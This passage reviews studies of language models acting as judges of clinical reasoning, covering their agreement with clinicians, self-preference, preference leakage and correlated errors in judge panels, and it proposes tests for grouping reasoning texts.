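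Because the judge's scores were mostly in the right order, the researchers could correct its strictness with isotonic regression, which maps one set of scores onto another without changing their order. This reduced the average gap between the judge's scores and the clinicians' to zero. The same method can't correct a judge that confuses two types of argument, because the types have no order.

The study also counted severe errors, cases in which the first panel considered a diagnosis dangerous and another rater scored its safety at least three points higher. The combined judges made such errors on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, and the second human panels on 16.7%. The percentages for the judges imply about 95 dangerous diagnoses, so 4.2% is four errors. The second panels' figure comes from at most two errors, so their true rate could be close to the judges' or several times higher. This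 is too little evidence to conclude that the judges are safer than specialists.

At least one judge made a severe error in eight cases, and in five of them most of the judges made it. Averaging three judges therefore did little to prevent severe errors, and the combined rate was slightly worse than o3's 3.2%. Some of these errors may not be the judges' fault. In one case, the panel marked a diagnosis down for leaving out tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it. In another, the panel's concern depended on the patient's age, which the judges had not received.

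### Tasks without a reference

Agreement was much lower in a study that gave the judging models a full set of criteria but no reference answer. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five judging models with six Rwandan clinicians. Both groups scored answers by five language models and by other clinicians to 524 questions from community health workers. The criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, included logical reasoning, omissions, likely harm and understanding of the local context.

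The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on 3, GPT-5 on 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 was too harsh on 8 criteria, and Gemini was too lenient on 8. A weighted combination of judges met the standard on 5 criteria, but the researchers had chosen the weights to fit these same clinicians' scores, so it would probably do worse on new scores. A plain average of the five judges met the standard on only 1.

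Even equivalence is a weak standard here, since a judge can have the right average while scoring the wrong answers highly. Agreement on individual answers was low:

| Pairs of raters | Average weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| A judge and a clinician | 0.22 |

This version of kappa penalises large differences in scores more than small ones. The clinicians' 0.32 is low even though the procedure favoured agreement. Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than a point apart, and the researchers dropped the cases in which the clinicians couldn't settle the difference. So the judging models fell short of an unreliable standard, and the clinicians' disagreement with each other explains some of the gap.

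The clinicians found some potential for demographic bias in the answers, but the judging models gave almost all perfect scores on this measure. The judges agreed with one another almost completely, yet missed what people with local knowledge had seen. Their prompt was simple and nobody had revised it, so a team that worked through such disagreements with clinicians might get better results.

### The same verdict for different reasons

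All these figures compare verdicts, but researchers studying reasoning also need to know whether the judge and the clinician give the same verdict for the same reasons. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked this for answers to patients' questions in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*. Three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini) each decided whether an answer left out something important and explained the decision. The answers came from two collections. In the first, of 540 answers, clinicians had marked each omission and how dangerous it was. The second had 1,281 answers, with criteria written by clinicians.

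The verdicts alone were poor at telling incomplete answers from complete ones, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

The reasons were further apart. When a judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons compared as follows:

| Reasons for the shared verdict | Share |
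|---|---|
| The same main omission | 24.6% |
| Partly the same | 45.2% |
| Entirely different | 30.2% |

In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician marked the answer incomplete because it did not warn against weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judging model also marked it incomplete, but for not listing signs that she should stop, such as painful contractions, or conditions that rule out lifting, such as pre-eclampsia. A table of verdicts would show this as agreement, though their reasons differed.

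The judges also missed half of the incomplete answers. They reached the clinician's verdict and gave the clinician's main reason for it in only about one in eight assessments of incomplete answers.

These percentages are uncertain for three reasons. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched, guided by a few examples that two of the researchers had labelled. For the larger collection, GPT-4.1 had applied the clinicians' criteria to the answers, so the "clinician" verdicts there are partly a model's. There are also more shared verdicts than the researchers' description allows. About 2,600 of them seem to come from a condition the researchers meant to exclude, in which the judge was given the clinicians' criteria. Including them would tend to make the reasons match more often.

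The most important gap is that the main results don't compare two clinicians' reasons. An answer can leave out several important things, and two doctors might well name different ones. If they gave the same main reason only 40% of the time, the judges' 24.6% would be much less alarming than if they did 90% of the time. Still, the study clearly shows that agreement on a verdict can't be taken as agreement on the reasons. This matters in a study of reasoning because the judge has to sort the reasons.

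### Why some tasks go better than others

In these studies, agreement with clinicians seems to depend more on the kind of task than on the strength of the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, reached a kappa of 0.85 on the surgical questions, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse on the Rwandan ones. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher on both kinds of question.

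Expert material about the specific case helped judges most. Zhou and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence for this, and DeLucia and colleagues found a similar contrast. When judges checked answers against criteria that clinicians had written for each question, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.93. When a model wrote the criteria, it was 0.50 or 0.51. The higher figures are inflated because GPT-4.1 had used the same clinician-written criteria to produce the verdicts the judges had to match. The two conditions also used different collections. The lower figures still show that a long checklist doesn't help unless someone with clinical knowledge has decided what belongs on it.

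General rules seem to help less on their own. Finer scoring scales and worked examples led DeLucia and colleagues' judges to call more answers incomplete, but the AUC hardly changed, so the judges had become stricter without getting better at telling good answers from bad. In the audit of German clinical texts described earlier, detailed rules made several judges worse. The rules for the surgical assistant instead broke the decision into small questions, most of which the judge could check against written guidance.

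Agreement also depends on the quality being judged. With the same reference, the judges in South Africa followed the panels' order better for the main diagnosis, which they could compare with the panel's, than for patient safety, which they had to infer. In the focus group, the models' kappa was highest for passages comparing people's dealings with AI to those with human staff (0.50, against 0.11 for the analysts). It was lowest for the collaborative involvement of patients (0.02, against only 0.15 for the analysts). Hill and colleagues suggest that codes like collaborative involvement depend more on inference than on what people explicitly said.

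### From scoring to grouping

Assigning texts to a frozen label set is the part of the method most similar to the successful studies. Agreement as high as for the surgical assistant is plausible if clinicians have written definitions that a reader can check against the text, such as "names another diagnosis and gives a finding against it". If the labels need interpretation, agreement is more likely to be close to that for the focus group, where both the models and the analysts reached a kappa of only 0.34.

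A judge that invents its own groups has no expert answer to compare with, so this task is closer to the ones without a reference. Hill and colleagues tested something similar by asking the models and the analysts to find their own themes in the transcript. A researcher scored from 1 to 5 how well each result covered the panel's 14 themes. The three models' averages ranged from 3.64 to 4.07, and the two analysts averaged 3.64 and 4.07. Only ChatGPT-5 met the researchers' standard for being no worse than the analysts, which allowed a shortfall of half a point. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single transcript and measure only whether a theme turned up somewhere. A judge could find every theme and still put many of the texts under the wrong one.

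A judge can also agree closely with clinicians on scores while making errors that would ruin a grouping. Suppose clinicians list five steps for a case. One explanation covers steps 1, 2 and 3, and another covers steps 3, 4 and 5. Both score 0.6, although they share only one step. Suppose also that the judge marks each step correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent. Its scores will usually be close, because a step it wrongly credits can cancel one it misses. But it will mark all five steps correctly for only 44% of explanations (0.85⁵), so more than half would be grouped with at least one step marked wrong.

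A team can still use the design that worked for Zhou and colleagues. Clinicians write down the steps or arguments that matter in each case, the judge marks which of them each explanation contains, and a program groups the explanations by their marks. This replaces the hardest task with many small ones that clinicians can check, and the team can report agreement for every step. The program should group by the few steps that would change treatment, since each extra step adds a chance of error. The list also needs the leftover category described earlier, because a source model's explanation may contain a good reason that the clinicians did not think of.

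## When the judge is one of the models being compared

A judge can agree with clinicians on most texts and still treat the source models unequally. For example, it could match clinicians on 90% of texts but make most of its mistakes in favour of one model. The judge is often a source model itself, as in Patel's study of reasoning graphs and in OpenMedEval, and the first bias to check for is then whether it favours its own texts.

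If the best model in a comparison is also the judge, it will rank its own text first most of the time even if it judges fairly. The rate at which a judge prefers its own text therefore reflects both self-preference and the quality of the text.

### Same text, different judges

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such a count can mislead. In 9,312 comparisons, judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) chose the better of two answers to everyday prompts. The simplest measure of bias is a judge's support for its own family's answers minus its support for the other families' answers. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi looked unbiased. But Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and across the four families the measure correlated at 0.95 with answer quality.

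The remedy is to compare different judges' verdicts on the same answers. The researchers compared Qwen's verdicts on Qwen answers with the other judges' verdicts on those answers, rather than with Qwen's verdicts on Yi answers. Answer quality is then the same on both sides of the comparison. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

### Eight models that judged one another

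*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), from a Stanford-led team, applied the same approach to medical answers. The team gave the 620 physicians' questions that Feng and colleagues had used to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered every question, then judged all eight answers to it. The judges saw the answers in random order, without the models' names. They scored each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked all eight from best to worst.

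The main measure is:

Answer Rank Bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model's own judge)

Rank 1 is the best. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2 positions. The largest possible bias is +7.

Answer Score Bias makes the same comparison with scores. It is the average score an answer gets from the model that wrote it, minus the average score it gets from the other judges. Own-Answer Win Rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge ranks its own answer above a competitor's, so unlike Answer Score Bias, it compares different answers.

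| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other judges | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
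| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last three columns are the study's own figures, and the two rank columns follow from its win rates and overall rankings. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average.

A judge's win rate on its own answers indicates bias only when compared with the rate implied by the other judges' rankings. Claude Opus 5's win rate would suggest strong bias on its own, but the other judges also put its answers near the top, and their rankings imply a win rate of about 86%. The two Qwen judges have low win rates that are still higher than the other judges' rankings imply. Qwen 3.8 27B wins 18.8% of its own comparisons, slightly above the implied 14% or so, and Qwen 3.5 122B wins 30.2%, compared with an implied rate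 of about 20%.

Answer Rank Bias is also limited by how far a judge can raise its own answers. The other judges already ranked Opus's answers at 2.0, so Opus could raise them by only about one position. Its score of +0.97 is close to that maximum, so it is not good evidence that Opus is less biased than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Score bias is harder to interpret because it also depends on how strict a judge is in general. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them above nearly every other model's. Terra probably scores all answers harshly.

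Ansari and colleagues published before physicians had finished their blinded review, so the study can't show which judges were wrong. A judge that disagrees with the other seven may be right, but all eight can't be. Ranks from 1 (best) to 8 add up to 36, but the ranks the judges gave their own answers add up to about 27.5. If each question has one correct ranking, then regardless of what the physicians decide, the judges must have overrated their own answers by about 1.07 positions on average.

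The researchers also changed the conditions of judging:

- Without the five criteria, the average bias on 100 of the questions was +1.26.
- With the models' names shown, it was +1.15 on 200 questions, compared with +1.24 on the same questions without names.
- Across medical specialties, it ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, no more variation than chance would produce.

Removing the criteria changed few clear preferences. With and without them, the judges agreed on the better of two answers 91.5% of the time.

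Choosing a different model from the same developer may not help much. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues write that this average can't separate a preference for one's own text from a preference for the family's, because it includes each model's ranking of its own answer. But if judges had no preference for the other model in their family, the average would be only about 0.6. Together with the 1.22 figure for a model's own answer, the 1.27 average implies that judges ranked their own answer about 1.4 positions higher than judges from other families did, and the other answer from their family about 1.2 positions higher.

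In the second part of the study, the eight models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient. Judges ranked the consultations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 at every length, with no clear trend as the consultations got longer. This was about half the average bias for single answers.

The consultations give another example of a misleading win rate. Qwen 3.5 122B's own-answer win rate fell from 72.6% after two turns to 29.9% after eight, but its rank bias fell only from +0.62 to +0.41. Most of the fall in the win rate came from the lower quality of its consultations, which dropped from first place overall to eighth.

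Each model wrote one answer per question and each judge ranked it once, so the study doesn't measure how much the results would change in a second run. With 620 questions, the averages are still precise (the 95% interval for the +1.22 is 1.18 to 1.26).

### Whether a reference answer removes the bias

Rouillard and colleagues found no self-preference in the three-judge panel in South Africa. They compared judges' scores for diagnoses from their own provider's models with their scores for other diagnoses. The difference was at most 0.041 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and it was not statistically significant for any of the four qualities scored.

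Part of the contrast with the Stanford-led study comes from how bias is measured. The eight score biases in the table average only +0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 5. General strictness cancels out of this average because each judge scores both itself and the other models. The two studies therefore differ by roughly 0.13 points, which looks much smaller than 1.22 positions against none. But a small difference in scores can change a ranking when the models are close, and the five models in the middle of the Stanford-led comparison were within 0.25 points of one another.

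The South African analysis could also have missed some bias. It adjusted for the case and the judge but, as described, not for the quality of the diagnosing model. Its published estimates combine the three judges, so if one judge scored its own provider's models too high and another scored its own provider's models too low, the two biases could cancel out.

Another possible explanation is that the judges in the South African study received the expert panel's diagnoses and reasoning, while those in the Stanford-led study had no reference answer. Comparing a text with a reference leaves less room for the judge's own preferences to affect the result. Two other studies suggest that a reference doesn't always remove the bias.

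In CLExEval, M. and colleagues had language models score reasoning about rare diagnoses. The judges knew the correct diagnosis, but HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, still scored its own texts 0.096 higher than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o-mini scored its own 0.051 higher. HuatuoGPT-o1's gap may be mostly leniency, since it passed all 138 of the texts it scored that experts had marked as failures. Leniency is a less likely explanation for GPT-4o-mini's gap, since it passed fewer of these failures than any other judge.

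Knowing the correct diagnosis helps a judge with only part of its assessment. GPT-4o-mini passed 15.5% of the texts that experts had failed for a wrong diagnosis, but 97% of those they had failed for poor reasoning about alternative diagnoses. A team that groups reasoning therefore can't assume that giving the judge an answer key will keep it impartial.

The other study's task is closer to assigning texts to a fixed set of labels. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five models supplied the missing word or term. Ten physicians and nine judges, including the same five models, labelled each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained.

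The researchers measured self-preference by comparing each judge's labels for its own answers with the labels judges from other families gave the same answers. Four of the five models called their own answers correct more often than those outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. Qwen3-4B did so 4.4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured another model from their own family, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

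The physicians' labels put the two best models 9.4 points apart, so a bias at the upper end of this range could reverse their order. A judge can also agree well with physicians overall and still favour its own answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four judges that did so, matched the physicians' consensus on 83.6% of a core set of answers.

These differences include each judge's general leniency toward all the models, because the formula does not subtract it. The judges saw the flashcard's answer but were told to use it for orientation and not to mark by it, whereas the South African judges were given theirs as the truth.

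| Study | Reference the judges received | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | None | +1.22 positions, or +0.17 on a 0-to-5 scale |
| Rouillard and colleagues | Experts' diagnoses and reasoning, as the truth | At most +0.04 on a 1-to-5 scale |
| M. and colleagues | Correct diagnosis | +0.05 and +0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale |
| Philipp and colleagues | Flashcard answer, as orientation | −4 to +16 percentage points |

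This pattern fits the idea that a reference helps when it covers everything the judge has to assess and the judge has to follow it. It doesn't prove this, because the studies also used different models, tasks and measures. None of the four compared the same judges' self-preference with and without a reference. A clinical team could make this comparison on its development set, using the reasoning steps its clinicians have already written as the reference.

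### Why a judge might favour its own text

A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better may choose its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the measured self-preference this explains. They took questions that a judge had itself answered badly, and replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model:

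excess = (votes for its own bad answer) − (votes for another model's bad answer)

On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of the vote and other models' wrong answers about 43% when both competed against the same better answer, an excess of 19 points for its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, using other models' wrong answers as a baseline in this way removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results remained statistically significant, often those for larger models. The models were mostly from 2024, and the tasks were not clinical.

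Uncertainty can't explain most of the Stanford-led study's results. A judge that ranked answers at random would give each one an average rank of 4.5, so uncertainty pulls ranks towards the middle. That could account for the two Qwen judges, whose weak answers moved up from 6.6 and 7.0. But the other six judges all ranked their own answers above the middle and higher than the other judges had, which random ranking wouldn't produce.

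Familiar wording is the most studied explanation for what remains. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for it because the model tends to choose words it assigns high probability. Awuni and colleagues measured perplexity for the first 400 characters of each answer. A judge typically gave each token a probability of about 50% in its own family's answers and 25% in other families'. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61%. They treat this figure as descriptive, not causal, because a text could be both more predictable and better by that judge's standards.

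Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 written sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's choices without being told which model had made them. A simple program could identify the model from its choices half the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Seven of the ten judges gave their own choices higher scores on average. But the preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

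Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference, since a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But the experiment can also support a narrower explanation, that self-preference depends on familiar wording. Every model chose from the same sentences, so a judge's own choices did not necessarily have lower perplexity than the other models' choices. If the narrower explanation is right, self-preference should disappear in this kind of test.

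Wording can't fully explain apparent self-preference, because the answers in the German benchmark were only a word or a short term. A simpler cause seems likely there, which is that the error that leads a model to write a wrong answer will often also lead it to mark that answer correct. In the figures, this shared error between judge and source model looks the same as self-preference. Physicians abstained more often on questions they found hard, while seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. This suggests that judges could reduce the effect of such errors by abstaining more often on hard questions.

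A judge might also recognise its own text and favour it for that reason. In the Stanford-led study, showing the names slightly reduced the bias, which seems to count against this. But Desai and colleagues found that recent models can often identify a text's developer without being told, so the judges may have identified the source even when the names were hidden.

Telling a judge who produced the work can affect the scores it gives. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues described the same choices to a judge as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Calling them the judge's own raised scores by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, regardless of who had made them. Overall scores for research proposals showed a smaller effect. It is unclear why the models' real names didn't have this effect on medical answers. One possibility is that a model doesn't reliably connect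 a product name with itself. A grouping prompt should never tell the judge that some of the texts are its own.

### A test for grouping

These studies all measured ranks, scores or labels for correctness. The tests below apply the same logic to groups of reasoning texts, which is an inference rather than an established method.

With a fixed label set, a team can hold the texts fixed and change the judge. Suppose clinicians decide in advance that one label is favourable, such as "names another diagnosis and gives a finding against it". The judge under test and several outside judges assign labels to the same texts, with these results for the favourable label:

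| | Judge under test | Outside judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own texts | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Other models' texts | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

The judge applies the label more freely than the outside judges to everyone's texts, by 5 points. That is leniency. The extra generosity to its own texts is:

excess = (60 − 45) − (50 − 45) = 10 points

The outside judges should come from different model families than the judge under test. Ideally, none of them wrote any of the texts, because their self-preference could otherwise change the 45% in the second row.

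A ten-point gap between how often the judge applies the label to its own model's texts and to the others' may still be chance. With 200 texts by the judge's own model and 600 by others, the margin of error could easily be about 8 points either way. Texts about the same patient tend to resemble one another, so the team should estimate the margin by resampling whole cases. Even a large gap doesn't prove that the judge applied the label too often to its own model's texts. Suppose it applied the label to 60% of those texts and 50% of the others. If clinicians who don't know which model wrote each text apply it to 60% and 45%, the judge's rate was right for its own model and too high for the others.

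The same calculation works for neutral labels. A judge that applies the label "risk factors" unusually often to its own texts would distort a comparison of how models reason, even though the label doesn't make those texts look better.

When a judge creates the groups, it can treat its own model differently without giving it a better score or label, for example by using its own reasoning as the norm. Suppose Model A usually calculates a risk score and the other models usually weigh the same findings in words. As the judge, Model A might create the groups "uses a risk score" and "does not use a risk score". Every text would be in the right group, but the second group would combine all the other models' different arguments and define them by the lack of a risk score.

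A team can test whether the judge's own texts shaped the categories by removing those texts, having the judge group the rest again, and using the adjusted Rand index to compare the new grouping of the remaining texts with the original one. The team then repeats the test with another model's texts removed instead. If the groups change much more when the judge's own texts are missing, those texts probably shaped the categories.

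A judge may also divide its own reasoning more finely than other models' reasoning, much as a specialist sees differences that a generalist would miss. Its own model would then appear to reason in more varied ways. One measure of variety is the chance that two texts drawn at random from the same model, with replacement, are in different groups:

variety = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of that model's texts in each group. If the judge spreads its own texts evenly over four groups, the variety is 0.75. If outside judges spread the same texts evenly over two groups, it is 0.50. The difference of 0.25 could arise just because this judge makes finer groups in general, so the team has to subtract the same difference measured on other models' texts, as it did with the labels. If that second difference is 0.05, the excess is 0.20.

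The finer groups may be right, since a model might detect real distinctions in arguments like its own. Clinicians can check this with the odd-one-out test described earlier, using pairs of groups that the judge separated and the outside judges merged. If they find the stray text no more often than they would by guessing, the extra groups probably don't reflect a difference that matters to them.

The judge can also show a preference in how it names groups. It might call a group of short explanations "focused" if it wrote most of them and "incomplete" if another model did. To check for this, the team can have clinicians read the texts in each group and name it themselves, without seeing which model wrote each text or what the judge called the group.

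## Errors that judges and source models share, and what reduces them

Even a judge that doesn't favour its own text can miss a mistake it would have made itself. In the earlier example of the suspected lung clot, suppose three of the four source models recommend a D-dimer blood test because a normal result would rule out a clot. That argument works for patients at low risk, but this woman has had recent surgery and has a fast pulse and a swollen calf. A clot would still be too likely after a normal result, so she needs a scan. If the judge also treats a normal D-dimer as ruling out a clot in anyone, it may present the shared mistake as a sound consensus, naming the group "safe exclusion by blood test" and criticising the fourth model for exposing her to needless radiation.

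The judge in this example grouped the texts correctly but described them wrongly. Shared errors can also make the groups wrong. A judge that doesn't account for the danger of heparin when the aorta has torn could merge two arguments that a clinician would separate. The measurements below come from models that answered questions, gave scores or assigned labels, and none comes from a judge that created its own groups.

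### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers.

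Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. An invented example with 100 questions shows why:

| | Weaker source model | Stronger source model |
|---|---|---|
| Source model is right | 70 | 90 |
| Judge is right | 80 | 80 |
| Both are right | 65 | 78 |
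| Both give the same wrong answer | 9 | 5 |
| Score from the judge | 74 | 83 |

The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 9, although the judge applies the same rule to both models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. It measured similarity with a variant of Cohen's kappa in which chance agreement depends on the two models' accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so that much agreement isn't evidence of similarity. The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

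Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. These correlations can't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. The study also found that, among 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

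Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent language models as judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Despite the different design, on the 84 rubric scores that Jev got most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did so 95% of the time.

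Some of these errors may be defensible answers, since most were on items where the human raters had also disagreed. Jev's errors on health conversations followed the same pattern.

A medical example comes from *CGBench* (2025), a benchmark for clinical genetics. For 74.6% of the samples in one of its tasks, none of the models tested gave a correct answer, so no method of choosing among their answers could have produced one.

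### Preference leakage

Developers often train a model (the "student") on text that another model (the "teacher") wrote. If the judge is the teacher or a close relative of it, it may favour the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem and measured it with pairs of students. Both students in a pair started as the same base model and learned from answers to the same 30,000 prompts, but a different teacher wrote the answers for each student. Each teacher then judged the two students against each other.

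Suppose student A wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Its average win rate is 50%, so its win rate with its own teacher is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20% above average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. Both teachers judge the same answers, so the difference can't come from the quality of the answers.

For students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text:

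| The judge and the writer of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Are the same model | 23.6% |
| Are linked by training: the writer had learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Belong to the same series in one family | 8.9% |
| Belong to different series in one family | 2.8% |

The effect was not universal. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers, the score was close to zero.

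The judges could not reliably recognise their students' text, but a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82% of the time. The students had therefore picked up recognisable habits of style or format. Hiding the models' names would leave these habits in place, and it did not remove self-preference in the Stanford-led study.

In a clinical comparison, a hospital's own model might have been trained on GPT-written answers, even if its name doesn't show this. A GPT judge could then favour that model while appearing to be independent of it. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for a team to rule this out.

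### Why a panel removes less error than it seems to

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges. Suppose three judges each decide whether a text contains a certain argument, each is wrong on 10% of texts, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

Now suppose that 5% of the texts mislead all three judges. Each judge still errs on 10% of texts overall, so it errs on 5.3% of the other texts (0.05 / 0.95), and those errors are independent. The majority is then wrong on:

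0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) = 0.058, or 5.8%

| | All errors independent | 5% of texts mislead all three |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| The judges disagree | 27.0% | 14.2% |

Adding six more judges misled by the same texts would lower the majority's error rate only to about 5.0%. Judges that share errors also disagree less often, so the less accurate panel looks more reliable.

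In the second column, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.47. Real judges come fairly close to this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information is:

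effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges (k = 9) with an average correlation r of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

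The correct label in that study was the majority choice of 100 people, who were sometimes closely divided, so some of the errors are debatable. The correlation was slightly higher (0.44) when the task was to choose the better of two responses. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Li, Yu and Li found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes on the same kind of task.

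Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a developer's models and 0.39 across developers, and the three most similar pairs all crossed developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may make little difference. If two judges wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they read, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both accept is:

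p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each err on 10% of cases, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of cases that both wrongly accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the judge chosen to lower the correlation errs on 15% of cases instead, that share is 4.3% and the gain disappears.

The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, measured with classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

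A panel can still be worth having if the team chooses its members by their errors. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with less accurate judges whose errors overlapped less. This raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and choosing members this way requires labelled cases.

### What each remedy removes, leaves and costs

| Remedy | Removes | Leaves | Costs |
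|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from outside the set | Preference for its own text | Shared errors and preference leakage | Very little |
| Panel from several developers | Errors peculiar to one judge | Errors that most of the judges share | A full run for each judge |
| Expert reference reasoning | Many errors on points the reference covers | Errors on other points, and the experts' own | Clinicians' time on every case |
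| Common style | Some preference for familiar style | Errors of substance | An extra run, and perhaps the differences under study |
| Planted errors | Nothing directly, but they reveal what the judge misses | Errors that nobody thought to plant | Clinicians' time to write and check them |
| Random sample | Errors in the texts that clinicians read | Errors in the rest, though the sample estimates how many | Clinicians' time on every sampled text |

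Using a judge from a different developer than the source models is a sensible default because it takes so little effort, but it is weak evidence that the judge will make different mistakes. In the data that Kim and colleagues used, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. A team can test candidate judges on clinical questions with known answers and prefer an accurate one whose mistakes differ from those of the source models.

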